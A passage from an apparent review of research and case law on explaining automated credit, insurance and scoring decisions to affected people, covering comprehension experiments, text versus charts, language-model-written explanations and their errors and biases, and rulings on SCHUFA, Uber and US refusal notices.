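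The quiz is weak evidence that layers help people understand a refusal. Of its seven questions, four were about credit terms, such as how an account becomes delinquent, two were about the technology, and one was about what the system had decided. None was about what John would have to change or whether the bank might have made a mistake. The layers may have helped mainly because the original text contained jargon, which the bank could have replaced with ordinary words.

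*Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021) compared more designs with the same loan system. This time the customer was called Mary. To get the loan, she had to raise the average age of her accounts from 73 to 80 months, increase the share of accounts that had never been delinquent from 87% to 89%, and let two months pass since her last credit inquiry. Sixty-eight students read this text with one of three additions:

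- more than 50 pages of background material, with a table of contents
- summaries that answered only "how" and "why" questions
- summaries that answered more kinds of questions, plus a box where readers could type their own

Students with the 50 pages did worse on the quiz than those who could ask their own questions (p = 0.009). They also did worse than those with the "how" and "why" summaries, though that result was borderline (p = 0.05). One student complained that there were "too many" links to the background material. These results are the clearest evidence of overload in any of the experiments. No bank would send a 50-page letter, but a link to a complete privacy policy might have a similar effect.

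Many of the students were studying computer science or AI, and the analysis included only those with middling scores on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, so they were not typical lay readers. A test with a program that predicts heart disease produced a weaker result in the same direction. Being able to ask questions made no clear difference to how long people took in either test.

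More recent work examines what readers wrongly infer from an explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one makes up for what the other leaves out. In the 2026 chatbot studies, further explanations did not reliably help by themselves, but they did when the chatbot also pointed out what the first explanation could not show.

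Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until somebody asks for it, but they did not test this. A reader who doesn't suspect a problem may never ask, and a company can put an embarrassing fact behind a link and still truthfully claim to have disclosed it.

### How long a letter can be

None of these experiments supports a maximum number of words or reasons, nor do they support the US practice of giving about four reasons. To find such a limit, researchers would have to send people refusals of different lengths and test whether they could spot an error or find a way to get the loan. The loan studies varied the length but collected only ratings, and the quizzes mostly tested people on background facts.

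The evidence gives better grounds for limiting unfamiliar terms than for limiting sentences. It also gives a bank reason to include the pass mark and a possible change, since readers ask for these, and to leave the full formula for those who want it. A first message to the applicant with 44 points might be:

> We refused your application because it scored 44 points and we require 50. You would have got the loan if you had asked for €8,000 instead of €12,000. You would also have got it without the missed card payment in March. Please tell us if our record of that payment is wrong.

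Below this, the bank could offer a complete list of her data, an explanation of how it calculates the points and a form for trying other loan amounts. The request to check the payment should stay in the message itself, because an applicant who doesn't suspect an error has little reason to open the list.

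## Experiments comparing text with charts, and text written by language models

Nearly all the explanations in these experiments consist of sentences, like the bank's message to its applicant. Binns and colleagues used only text to keep the comparison clean, so their choice is not a reason for a bank to avoid charts.

A bank also has practical reasons to use text. An employee can read a sentence out over the telephone, and a screen reader can read it to a customer who can't see the screen. Someone would first have to describe a chart in words. Charts can also be difficult for people with limited sight. *See What I Mean?* (2025) tested heatmaps, which use colour to show how much each part of an input matters, on 455 people. Those with visual impairments performed about as well as the others but were less confident, and a colour scheme designed for accessibility did not close the gap.

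Besides the practical reasons for using text, a common argument is that lay readers find it easier to understand. The experiments only partly support this.

### Whether text is easier to understand

The most relevant test for a refused applicant comes from VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They showed 252 American adults a series of refused loans, each with a counterfactual. Some participants saw the counterfactuals as a table of numbers, some as sentences, and some as a chart with a number line for each feature. Everyone answered twelve questions, four of each kind:

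- Which of three changes would most likely get the loan approved?
- Would a new application succeed?
- Which entry in an approved application would most likely lead to a refusal if it changed slightly?

The format made no difference to the scores (p = 0.75). In a further analysis, the results were about 22 times more likely if format has no effect than if it has one. The format also didn't affect people's satisfaction or trust in the model. But people given charts finished the questions faster, in 6.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people given sentences.

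Whether people saw exact values or ranges mattered much more. About half of the participants saw exact values, such as an income of $854, and the others saw ranges, such as $412 to $1,013, within which the model was certain to approve the loan. People with ranges answered 9.2 of the twelve questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for people with exact values. Part of this gap comes from the questions, since a single value doesn't show what happens to an application that differs from it. Of the 125 people with exact values, 45 assumed that an application close to the value would probably succeed, which is often false. But real applicants have the same problem, because few can make their income match the exact amount in a letter.

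A bank can turn a value into a range with two more words:

> You would have got the loan if you had asked for €8,000 or less.

This is true of the bank's points formula, where a smaller loan always adds points. With a complex model, the bank would have to check the smaller amounts too, because the model might refuse a smaller loan and approve a larger one. The German loan model, for example, refused someone a loan of 1,344 but would have approved 1,382.

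People may feel they understand text better than charts even if it doesn't improve their scores. Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, using QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In the study, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students read about invented patients. The explanations used either SHAP or a simpler method called Occlusion-1, which replaces one of the patient's features with a healthy person's value and measures how much the predicted risk changes. Participants saw the SHAP shares as a bar chart, and the Occlusion-1 figures as either a bar chart or a list of short statements. They rated their understanding and trust from 0 to 10.

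| Explanation | Felt understanding, public | Felt understanding, students | Trust, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 | 4.82 |
| Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 | 5.06 |
| Occlusion-1 text | 6.55 | 6.73 | 5.41 |

Members of the public felt they understood the text significantly better than either chart. The medical students also preferred the text to the SHAP chart, but rated the Occlusion-1 chart about as highly as the text. Familiarity with charts may explain the difference between the two groups, though the study did not test this. Rago and colleagues conclude that format is often more important than content. However, they did not include a text version of SHAP because they thought any simple wording would misrepresent it, so their design can't fully separate the effects of format and content.

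The ratings also don't show that anyone understood the figures. When participants had to choose the correct meaning of a percentage from four definitions, the public did no better than guessing. (The researchers combined the Occlusion-1 chart and text for this test, so it doesn't show whether text helped.) In one of their examples, a patient has a predicted risk of 31.9%. According to the text, difficulty swallowing increased this risk by about 31%, her age by 29%, indigestion by 22%, smoking by 18% and loss of appetite by 11%, while her weight reduced it by 2%. Each statement is easy to read, but a reader who adds up the figures will get a meaningless total of about 108%, more than three times her whole risk. The figures overlap because taking away any one factor also weakens the effect of the others.

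In 2021, Szymanski and colleagues compared how users with differing expertise responded to textual, visual and combined explanations of how long an article would take to read. According to Rago and colleagues, lay users preferred the visual explanations but often misinterpreted them. VanNostrand and colleagues report that tested understanding was best with the combined explanations.

Combining text with visuals also did better in a later experiment on health advice. In *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, 2023), 262 people who had lived with chronic pain used an app that recommended exercises and reading. They first saw either a written or a visual explanation of the recommendations, then both together. The combination was preferred by 83.7% of those who started with the visual explanation and 73.7% of those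 who started with the text. People found the combination more useful, but they didn't trust it more or find it more transparent.

The visual explanation only highlighted which of the person's answers had led to the recommendation, and some participants saw it as a summary rather than an explanation. The text added a reason, for instance that negative emotions make people feel pain more strongly. People may therefore have wanted a reason, rather than text as such. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood the advice better. Everyone also saw the combination of the two second, when they already knew the app.

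Format can also change what people consider fair. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) asked people which features two models should use, one predicting loan defaults and the other predicting reoffending. They recruited 80 people and analysed the answers of 75. Half the participants explored the data in scatterplots and half in written summaries. Those who read the summaries were more willing to include features such as the loan amount or the number of earlier convictions, but less willing to include age. Participants' fairness ratings closely followed their choices of features.

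So a bank can't assume that text will make a criterion look more or less fair. The summaries also sorted people into three groups, which removed much of the detail in the scatterplots and may have influenced participants as much as the format did. One participant found the scatterplots "incredibly difficult" to decipher.

### When text is too convincing

A reader who finds a text clear may be less inclined to question it. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students, who each judged 80 chest X-rays with help from an AI system. It suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a written explanation, with a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the suggestion, or with both.

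When the system's suggestion was wrong, participants were right 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both. Text did the most harm when its medical information was mostly correct but the suggestion was wrong. Participants were then about 10 points more likely to agree with the system than when they had no explanation.

Text helped in the opposite situation, when the system was right but its explanation was poor. People who read text were then correct more often than people who saw a heatmap, because they agreed with the system anyway. Across all the images, these gains and losses cancelled out. Text made people agree with the system more often (in 67.3% of cases, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions), but it didn't make them better at recognising when the system was right.

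The participants seem not to have noticed this. They liked the system with written explanations best and the one with heatmaps least. They also estimated that the heatmap system was 17% less accurate than the text system, although the same model made all the suggestions.

This is indirect evidence about people who receive a refusal. The doctors had medical training and were deciding whether to take advice, whereas the loan applicant is deciding whether to object to a decision the bank has already made. She has less knowledge for checking the bank's reasons, so a plausible text could persuade her even more. But she wanted the loan, which gives her a motive the doctors lacked to look for mistakes. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different for her. The danger of true details supporting a wrong conclusion also applies to her, because a letter can describe most of her file correctly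 and still rest on a missed payment that wasn't hers.

Participants did best with both text and a heatmap, provided the quality of the explanation matched that of the suggestion. Accuracy was then 7.1 points higher than with text alone. A loan application has no image to highlight, but listing the applicant's data beside the text might help in a similar way, by letting her check the sentences against it.

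### How a language model writes an explanation

The explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study came from a model trained on doctors' reports. Companies can now get similarly fluent text from general-purpose language models. Two early systems, XAIstories by Martens and colleagues and Explingo by Zytek and colleagues, use such models to turn SHAP shares into prose.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports that readers found the XAIstories version of SHAP much easier to comprehend than the original, and that both lay readers and experts preferred it. Martens also worked on the XAIstories paper. But *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the tests of XAIstories, Explingo and similar systems used ratings, comprehension surveys and automated grading, and that none measured whether the text helped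 anyone make a better decision.

In a system of this type, one program makes the prediction, a second calculates the SHAP shares, and a language model then receives a long instruction, called a prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues built theirs from five parts:

1. a description of the data and of what the model predicts
2. an explanation of what SHAP shares mean
3. the applicant's entries, with the average or typical values among people the model accepted, the predicted probability and the threshold
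4. the three features with the largest shares, and the size and direction of each share
5. the task, with rules about content and style

For one refused loan, the resulting letter said the reason was a 70% likelihood of credit risk. It named the length of the loan as the most important factor, because 48 months was "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. It also mentioned the applicant's bank balance and said that the credit history had counted in the applicant's favour. The letter is much easier to read than a list of three shares.

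The prompt, however, listed all 17 features that the loan model used but gave the shares of only three. Anything the language model wrote about how the other 14 affected the result would therefore be a guess.

The averages can also mislead the language model. Suppose the average applicant at the bank with the points formula asks for €10,000, the average approved applicant asks for €9,000, and someone applies for €9,500. Measured against all applicants, the loan amount gives her a positive share of 0.75 points. But she asked for more than the average approved applicant, and a language model given that average could easily write that the amount counted against her. Both comparisons are correct, but the explanation would be wrong, because the amount raised her score relative to the average applicant's.

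### Reasons the model never used

Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish a description, which restates the SHAP shares in words, from a narrative, which connects the features and the decision as causes and effects. SHAP shares contain no such connections, so the language model has to draw most of the causal story from what it has learned about people and money in general.

Imagine that the bank gives a language model the file of the applicant with 44 points and gets this text:

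> We refused your application mainly because of your income and a recent missed payment, which suggest that you are under financial strain. Your two years at the same address counted in your favour, but not enough to change the result.

| Words in the text | What the formula does | Would comparing the text with the SHAP shares reveal a problem? |
|---|---|---|
| "mainly because of your income and a … missed payment" | Each lowers her score by 6 points compared with the average | No, this is correct |
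| "recent" | It counts missed payments, whatever their date | No |
| "under financial strain" | It doesn't estimate this | No |
| "two years … counted in your favour" | They lower her score by 4 points compared with the average | Yes, the sign is wrong |

"Financial strain" is the most harmful addition because it sounds like the bank's real reason. The applicant might send the bank proof of her savings, which the formula doesn't consider, instead of checking the missed payment. The text would also fail the CJEU's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". If the bank used the same phrase for everyone with a low income and a missed payment, its employees might also come to believe that financial strain was the real reason.

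Van den Bulck and colleagues found that language models do make plausible but false statements of this general type. They took 100 unfavourable predictions from each of four datasets, about German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school pupils and American law students, and had five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI explain them. In some prompts the researchers gave the person's correct protected attributes, such as sex, age or race. In others they left these out, or changed one, for example from female to male, and kept the rest of the file the same. The prediction models had never used these attributes, so the change should not have affected the explanation.

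When the prompt included the attributes, the language models gave less explanation to some groups or described them more negatively. These were groups that have faced discrimination in the past or that people commonly associate with poor results in that field. Leaving the attributes out removed most of this effect.

It didn't remove the differences in accuracy, which arose because certain entries in a file prompted the false statements and were more common in some groups than in others. A more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy but not those in tone and detail, so a bank would need both remedies. The bank would also have to test the finished letters separately, since a fair prediction model and correct SHAP shares don't guarantee that the language model will describe everyone equally well.

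### Whether the text helps

Automated graders usually give explanations written by language models high marks. In 2025, Lukassen and colleagues evaluated 660 such explanations, which scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The following year they tested whether texts of this standard were useful, using a model that predicts a household's weekly electricity consumption.

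In one of five tasks, readers estimated how far a prediction would be from the true figure, choosing from four ranges. They were right 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP shares and statistics on the model's accuracy, and 39.2% of the time when also given a written explanation. The difference was not significant. The text did not improve readers' accuracy in any of the other four tasks either.

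The text did make readers more confident. A control experiment suggested that any text would have this effect, whatever its content, much as an empty phrase made German refusal letters seem fairer. In the most worrying task, the researchers gave the prediction model unusual inputs for which its results were unreliable. Readers of the written explanations were less likely to notice, because the text made the strange inputs seem reasonable.

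However, the "readers" meant to represent people without expertise were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the same language models that had written the explanations. A language model can easily process a table of SHAP shares, so it has little to gain from a prose version, which might greatly help a person who can't read the table. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether such texts help lay readers. It is better evidence against relying on automated grades, because texts that language models graded as excellent brought no measurable benefit to the language models that read them.

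### Checking the text

A bank could have a program compare each text with the figures behind it. *How good is my story?* (2024) proposed measures for this, including whether the text ranks the features in the right order and gives each one the right sign. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses similar checks to correct errors before anyone reads the text:

1. A language model writes the explanation.
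2. A second component extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives each feature.
3. It compares these with the SHAP table and lists any mismatches.
4. A third component looks up the correct entries and sends the writer instructions for a new version.

This procedure would catch the sentence about the two years at the applicant's address but not "recent" or "financial strain", because neither is a rank, a sign or a value. It also depends on a language model reading the text correctly, and vague wording such as "your circumstances played a part" gives the model little to extract.

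Measures of coverage have a similar gap, because a text could mention every important feature and give an invented reason for each. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that over 30 runs its narratives mentioned features that made up about 94% of the total SHAP weight, which is a good result for completeness. The narratives also scored 0.79 for making sense to people, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP figures alone.

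Counterfactuals allow a stronger check. If the text says "with a loan of €8,000, you would have been approved", a program can extract the amount, put it in the applicant's file and rerun the bank's real model. If the model still rejects the application, the sentence is wrong, however natural it sounds. "Mainly because of your income" can't be tested as simply, because whether it is true depends on the method and the comparison the bank has chosen. A bank that wants language models to write its letters therefore has a good reason to base the letters on counterfactuals.

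### Restricting the wording

Another approach is to limit what the language model can invent. Lukassen and colleagues restricted it to six bullet points and 200 words, but a false cause can be stated in two or three words. Restricting the information in the prompt would be more effective. A bank could leave out protected attributes and any feature whose effect it doesn't give the model. The model could then write about the missed payment but not speculate about the applicant's age or job. Van den Bulck and colleagues argue that a coherent narrative requires the person's actual entries, but it doesn't obviously require entries the letter won't mention.

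The bank could also forbid causal claims and allow only statements that an entry raised or lowered the score. The narrative would then be a description again, and would probably lose some of what readers liked about it, because the people with chronic pain valued text largely for giving reasons. As a compromise, the bank could write one approved reason for each feature, taken from its lending policy, and let the language model choose and arrange these reasons but not add to them.

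At that point the result is close to a template, and the bank may not need a language model for each letter. It could instead use one in advance to draft a template for every pair of features, which would be tedious to do by hand. If employees who know the scoring rules checked these templates, someone at the bank would have approved every reason that appears in a letter.

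## What legal experts say and what companies send

A court might find that a bank's letters explain too little, even if the bank has checked every reason in them. Courts have ruled on few such letters so far, so some researchers have asked lawyers what they would accept. Others have studied what companies send when people ask for an explanation.

### Nine lawyers and a refused loan

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts the output of common explanation methods and asked whether it would comply with the GDPR. They approached about thirty specialists. Nine completed an online questionnaire, and six gave interviews of about half an hour. The study appeared in January 2025, a month before the CJEU ruled in CK's case, so the experts could not refer to that judgment.

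The experts took the role of a bank's in-house legal adviser. The bank in the scenario refuses customers whose estimated risk is too high, and wants to send them an explanation. Its model had learned from records of German loans from the 1970s. (To modernise the data, the researchers turned marks into euros and telephones into electric cars.)

Every expert saw a global SHAP chart, which ranks the features by their average effect on the model's results. Each also saw two of three local explanations:

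- **Local SHAP:** charts of how each feature moved this customer's result away from the average.
- **DICE:** a table of the customer's 20 entries, next to two altered versions that the model would have accepted.
- **LORE:** an if-then rule that covers the refusal, and another that would have led to approval.

Each came with a short description, but none resembled a letter to a customer. According to the LORE rules, the customer's "checking_account" had to be above 0.50 instead of at most 0.16, which means nothing to someone who doesn't know how the researchers had coded the data. The DICE table was more readable, but its content was odd. As a sentence, one of its two counterfactuals would be:

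> You would have got the loan if you had had an overdrawn current account instead of no current account, and if at least three people had depended on you financially.

This describes the model accurately, but no bank would want to send it. The other counterfactual also included the overdrawn account, but replaced the dependants with a guarantor, whom a customer might at least be able to find.

The experts rated each explanation on several points. With so few of them, the direction of opinion matters more than the exact numbers.

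| | Global SHAP | Local SHAP | DICE | LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who saw it | 9 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Is it clear to an average person? | Mostly no | Split | Mostly no | Split |
| Does it give enough information about the reasons? | Mostly no | No, by a small majority | Split | Mostly no |
| Can the customer use it to contest the decision? | Mostly no | Split | Yes, by a small majority | No or undecided |
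| Can the customer check that the decision was lawful and fair? | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Split |

DICE was the only method that a majority considered good enough for contesting a decision. This seems to conflict with Huang and Grote's argument that counterfactuals about changeable features do little to help people contest one. One expert argued much the same, writing that the explanation "seems great to make a customer happy" but didn't help to assess the risk of discrimination. Another approved because the customer could verify that the bank had entered her data correctly. That benefit comes from the table's list of 20 entries, not from the counterfactuals beside it, so customers would lose it if a bank turned the table into one sentence.

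No method convinced a majority that a customer could check whether the decision was lawful. In the interviews, two experts wanted the bank to add a justification, as Górski does, but one interviewee thought such explanations are for understanding causes, not for showing that a decision was lawful.

The researchers presented each explanation twice, once for a customer who went on to default and once for a customer who would have repaid. The experts' answers hardly differed between the two cases. One wrote that what matters is how the model works, whatever the result. This makes legal sense, because people have a right to an explanation whether or not the bank made a mistake. But it also means the ratings can't show whether an explanation would help the wrongly refused customer discover the mistake.

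In the questionnaire, the experts generally saw no conflict between the explanations and the bank's interests, such as its intellectual property. Opinion was more divided in the interviews. One expert saw "conflicts in many dimensions", but most still leaned towards seeing no serious problem.

State and colleagues recommend combining local with global explanations and text with charts, in easy language and without mathematics. They also suggest adding the reasons behind the decision, offering more detail in layers, and providing translations and audio versions. They warn against using one fixed format for every case, citing cookie banners, which were supposed to give people control over their data but ended up steering their choices. Some of this fits the experiments with lay readers. But Xuan and colleagues found that people given several explanations at once still tended to pick a favourite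 and misread it. A combination therefore needs some guidance on which part answers which question.

State and colleagues also discuss a broader approach by Huynh and others, who worked with regulators in 2021 to draw up 13 categories of explanation for a loan decision. Their system uses a record of how the data were processed to write explanations in eight of these categories. These can include how the bank collected the data, which none of the four methods in the expert study can show. Someone whose file contains another person's debt may find it more useful to know where the entry came from than how much it affected the decision.

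### What experts can tell us about customers

The nine specialists interviewed are a poor substitute for lay readers, but they still had difficulty. One found the explanations hard even after having "read a paper or two" on the subject. A bank should not expect its customers to understand a chart that a specialist in automated decisions cannot follow.

An expert who finds an explanation clear may be relying on knowledge that customers lack. The experts were also only guessing that plain text would suit an average customer better than a chart, and one interviewee doubted that an average customer exists. When VanNostrand and colleagues tested lay readers, the format made no difference to the readers' scores.

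The experts' legal opinions deserve more weight, but they also need caution because most participants were academics from the researchers' own professional network, and State and colleagues acknowledge that some questions were leading. They don't conclude that any method complies with the GDPR. Their main legal finding is that experts judge an explanation by whether people can use it to exercise their rights. The CJEU took the same approach a month later.

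### What insurers send

To find out what ordinary customers receive, Dexe, Franke and colleagues recruited one customer from each of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden for *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022). Each customer cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, asked how the insurer had set the price of their home insurance, and offered to accept either formulas or a description in words. The insurers didn't know the requests were part of a study, so they had no reason to take special care.

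Two insurers never replied. One Swedish insurer answered within two hours, and another took two and a half months. Outside Finland, the replies ran from 45 to 661 words, and some came with long attachments about data protection, including 20 pages sent to one Danish customer.

Of the 24 insurers that replied, 21 named at least one factor that affected the price, most often the address. Only four described how they used any of these factors, and none gave what looked like a complete account.

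In a typical reply, an insurer in Sweden wrote that it uses all the data it has, and mentioned the customer's address, age, household size, years with the company and number of claims. It added that it wants the premium to be as fair as possible and that insurance spreads risk over many people. It refused to disclose its formulas, which it considered critical to its business, and said it had no obligation to do so.

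Every sentence of this reply is easy to read, but the insurer could send the same reply to any customer. The customer could not tell from it whether the insurer had recorded five claims instead of one, or whether their age had raised or lowered the price, or by how much.

Two Danish insurers did much better. They gave the customers' own entries, such as two people in the household and a hard roof, and the exact price reductions used in the calculation. A customer with a thatched roof would notice at once that the roof type was wrong. One insurer also explained that the price rises with the risk of a claim, and gave local flooding and burglary as examples. Its reply came closest to what the CJEU later required, because it contained personal data, amounts and a general principle.

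Dexe and colleagues compared the replies with the four explanation styles that Binns and colleagues had tested. Nearly all the insurers listed inputs without saying how they affected the premium. None of the 26 customers received a similar case, group statistics or a counterfactual, even though researchers were comparing the effects of different counterfactuals at the time. A sentence such as "your premium would be €40 lower with an approved lock" would have told them more than most of the replies did.

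Several insurers refused to go into detail because they considered the tariff a business secret. The complexity of the models probably doesn't explain the vagueness. Dexe and colleagues cite interviews from 2021 in which insurers expected AI to be valuable but did not yet use it much, so many premiums presumably came from ordinary tariffs, which are easier to explain than a neural network.

Another possible reason is that the insurers relied on what customers already know. Dexe and colleagues cite the psychologists Wilson and Keil, who argued in 1998 that people get by with surprisingly shallow explanations in everyday life. Most customers can guess why an insurer asks for their address. But Dexe and colleagues doubt that a company could use this as a legal defence. It would be a weak one, because knowing that the address matters doesn't tell customers how much it added to their premium.

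### Whether the insurers had to answer

Some insurers denied that they owed an explanation. A Finnish company wrote that pricing "is not a decision, but an offer" of a price. Another Finnish company said that an employee made the final decision, and a Polish one said that its automated system only had a supporting role. These statements may be true, but they also take the companies outside the part of the GDPR that creates the clearest duty to explain.

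It is unclear how far the duty extends beyond fully automated decisions, partly because the translations differ. The English version of Article 15(1)(h) can easily be read as requiring meaningful information only about the decisions covered by Article 22. The Swedish version lacks a comma, and the Finnish version includes "among other things", so both fit a broader duty better. Dexe and colleagues concluded that there was no clear breach of the law, except where two requests went unanswered and a third was answered far too late.

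They wrote this in 2022, before the CK judgment. A list of data categories would now hardly count as an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", but an insurer can still argue that setting a premium isn't the kind of decision that requires such an explanation.

The study has limits. The volunteers came largely from the researchers' own circles, and one reply per company isn't enough to tell whether the company treats everybody alike. Home insurance also matters less to most people than a loan or a job, and the study didn't test whether the customers understood their replies. However, the insurers covered between 40% and 95% of the market in each country, so the replies are unlikely to be exceptions. Dexe and colleagues also discuss an earlier study by Sørum and Presthus, in which 15 companies in various consumer markets received similar requests and none explained its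 algorithms.

*The right of access in automated decision-making* (Custers and Heijne, 2022) draws on a questionnaire about how the right works in practice, completed by data protection authorities in 21 of 30 European countries, and on interviews with seven experts from privacy organisations in France, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands. Respondents thought companies should provide most of the types of information the study asked about, but reported that companies rarely or never did so. Companies often invoked trade secrets to limit or block a request.

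This evidence is second-hand, and authorities hear mainly from people who complain. Still, it agrees with the insurers' replies, which the other researchers collected directly.

Custers and Heijne also compare the explanation a company should give with what a patient needs to know about a painkiller. She needs to know what it is for, how to take it, its limits and its possible side effects, but not its chemical formula. By the same reasoning, a bank needn't send the applicant its code, but telling her only that it uses machine learning would raise more questions than it answered. They add that a model that keeps learning may later give a different result for the same data. An explanation of such a model is reliable only for the version that made the decision, so it would help if the letter gave the date.

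### The SCHUFA letters

SCHUFA's letters to the people it scores contained more detail than most of the insurers' replies, so they are a better test of how much detail is enough. On 21 October 2026, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on four cases about these letters. According to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026), the complaint was that the scoring was opaque and the information inadequate.

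According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, each claimant had received a letter in 2023 that listed the data SCHUFA held. A table gave every score that SCHUFA had sent to companies about them in the previous twelve months. For each score it showed the date, the name, the value, a rating level and the probability that the person would meet their obligations. It also contained a risk rating for each type of data:

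- general data, such as date of birth, gender and number of addresses
- past payment defaults
- credit activity in the previous year, such as applications for credit cards
- use of credit, such as the amount borrowed
- length of credit history
- in some cases, address data

A claimant could therefore see, for example, that SCHUFA rated her use of credit as riskier than her credit history, but not what had led to either rating or how much each one counted.

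The Federal Court of Justice identified these two gaps. If a score really decided whether a company would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other. It can't refuse with a general claim that this would reveal a business secret. An explanation of this kind could still be short. With invented facts, part of it might be:

> We rated your use of credit as riskier than average because you have four loans. In our records, people with more than two loans fall behind on payments more often. This rating lowered your score about twice as much as the rating for your short credit history.

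The last sentence would be the hardest to get right because "twice as much", like a SHAP share, depends on whom SCHUFA compares the person with. A company that gives such a figure should therefore say which comparison it used.

### Why the cases went back to Dresden

Despite these reasons, SCHUFA won all four appeals. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the October 2025 rulings of the Higher Regional Court in Dresden wherever they had gone against SCHUFA, and ordered new hearings. The Dresden court must now examine separately whether each score decided what a bank or shop did. The claimants must also rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague.

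This requirement follows from the CJEU's earlier judgment on SCHUFA, under which a score counts as an automated decision only if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. This is hard for a claimant to prove, because she usually knows only that the bank refused her, not how it used the score. According to Rijo, the Federal Court of Justice named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers on this point.

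Three weeks before the ruling, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, criticised most German courts for keeping their old position after the CJEU's decisions and finding new arguments for it. The title, roughly "the principle of ineffectiveness", is a play on the duty of national courts to make EU law effective. The October judgments address part of this criticism by rejecting the blanket claim of secrecy and requiring less of consumers. But the claimants, who got their letters in 2023, still don't have the explanation they asked for.

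### A score that no lender saw

Each letter also gave the claimant a "base score", a percentage with a theoretical maximum of 100%. SCHUFA calculated this score only for people who asked about themselves, and companies received other scores designed for their purposes. The Federal Court of Justice doubted whether the GDPR's right to an explanation covers the base score, since no lender had based a decision on it.

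A case before the Higher Regional Court in Nuremberg shows how much SCHUFA's figures for one person can differ. According to OLG Nürnberg's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 24.06.2025* (2025), SCHUFA reported a man to three banks in July 2022 as a "very critical risk", with a probability of 1.93% or 3.92% that he would meet his obligations. The base score it calculated for him in April 2023 was 9.91%. His data may have changed in the meantime, so the method may not explain the whole gap. All the figures are very low, but for someone close to a bank's threshold, a difference of a few points could determine whether the bank approves or refuses the application.

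The doubt about the base score makes legal sense, because a right to learn how a decision was made doesn't obviously extend to a figure that played no part in it. But it is awkward for consumers, who naturally ask about the figure they were given. A clear explanation of that figure could mislead them about the one used in the decision. CK had the same problem with her two scores. A letter could avoid it by explaining the score the lender used and leaving the other out.

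If SCHUFA calculated the scores for lenders by adjusting the base score for each industry, an explanation of the base score would be a large part of the explanation that people are entitled to. The full explanation would also need a sentence on the adjustment.

### Whether people can recalculate the new score

The four letters concern SCHUFA's old system, which produced six industry scores from more than 250 criteria, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). The new score uses twelve criteria. Its points table provides much of what the Federal Court of Justice found missing, because the points for each criterion show both how SCHUFA rates an entry and how much that entry counts.

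SCHUFA's assurance that people can do the sum themselves is plausible, since it needs only addition, but it is not evidence from a test with readers. When Xuan and colleagues showed people all of a simple model, those people got only half of the answerable questions right. A points table is easier than most formulas, but people may struggle to match their own circumstances to its categories, for instance if they have closed one bank account and opened another.

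A person who calculates the same total as SCHUFA confirms only that SCHUFA followed its table. If she copies a wrong entry from her file, she will reproduce the wrong score, so she has to compare the entries with her own records to find the error. She also can't learn from the total what score a bank requires. Someone with 695 points, like the consumer who complained to vzbv, can check every point without learning whether 700 would have been enough.

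The new score does make some useful explanations easy. The agency could tell a person how many points she would gain if an entry were corrected, and she could check the answer herself, which she could not do with any explanation of a billion-parameter model.

### Drivers and automated suspensions

Explanations can matter even more to people who earn their living through a platform. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had reviewed the cases. The court considered this review little more than symbolic, treated the decisions as automated and ordered Uber to explain them. A driver who is told only that he committed "fraud" can't defend himself, because he doesn't know which trips the company means or what made them look suspicious.

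The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber €824,990,000 and criticised the information it gave its drivers. Uber is challenging the fine. An insurer that sends one customer a vague reply risks little if the worst outcome is an order to write a better letter, but the possibility of a fine this large would justify a great deal of work on explanations.

### American refusal notices

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require an American lender to either give its reasons with a credit refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The duty applies whether a model or an employee made the decision.

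The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the required score. Few of the insurers' replies would pass this test, because a list of everything the company considers doesn't identify what counted against a particular customer.

The regulation sets no maximum number of reasons, but the official commentary states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It gives no evidence for this number, and the experiments on information overload don't support it either. The official sample form includes the phrase "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others". Applicants may find a short list of such phrases harder to use than six plain sentences, including one about a missed card payment in March.

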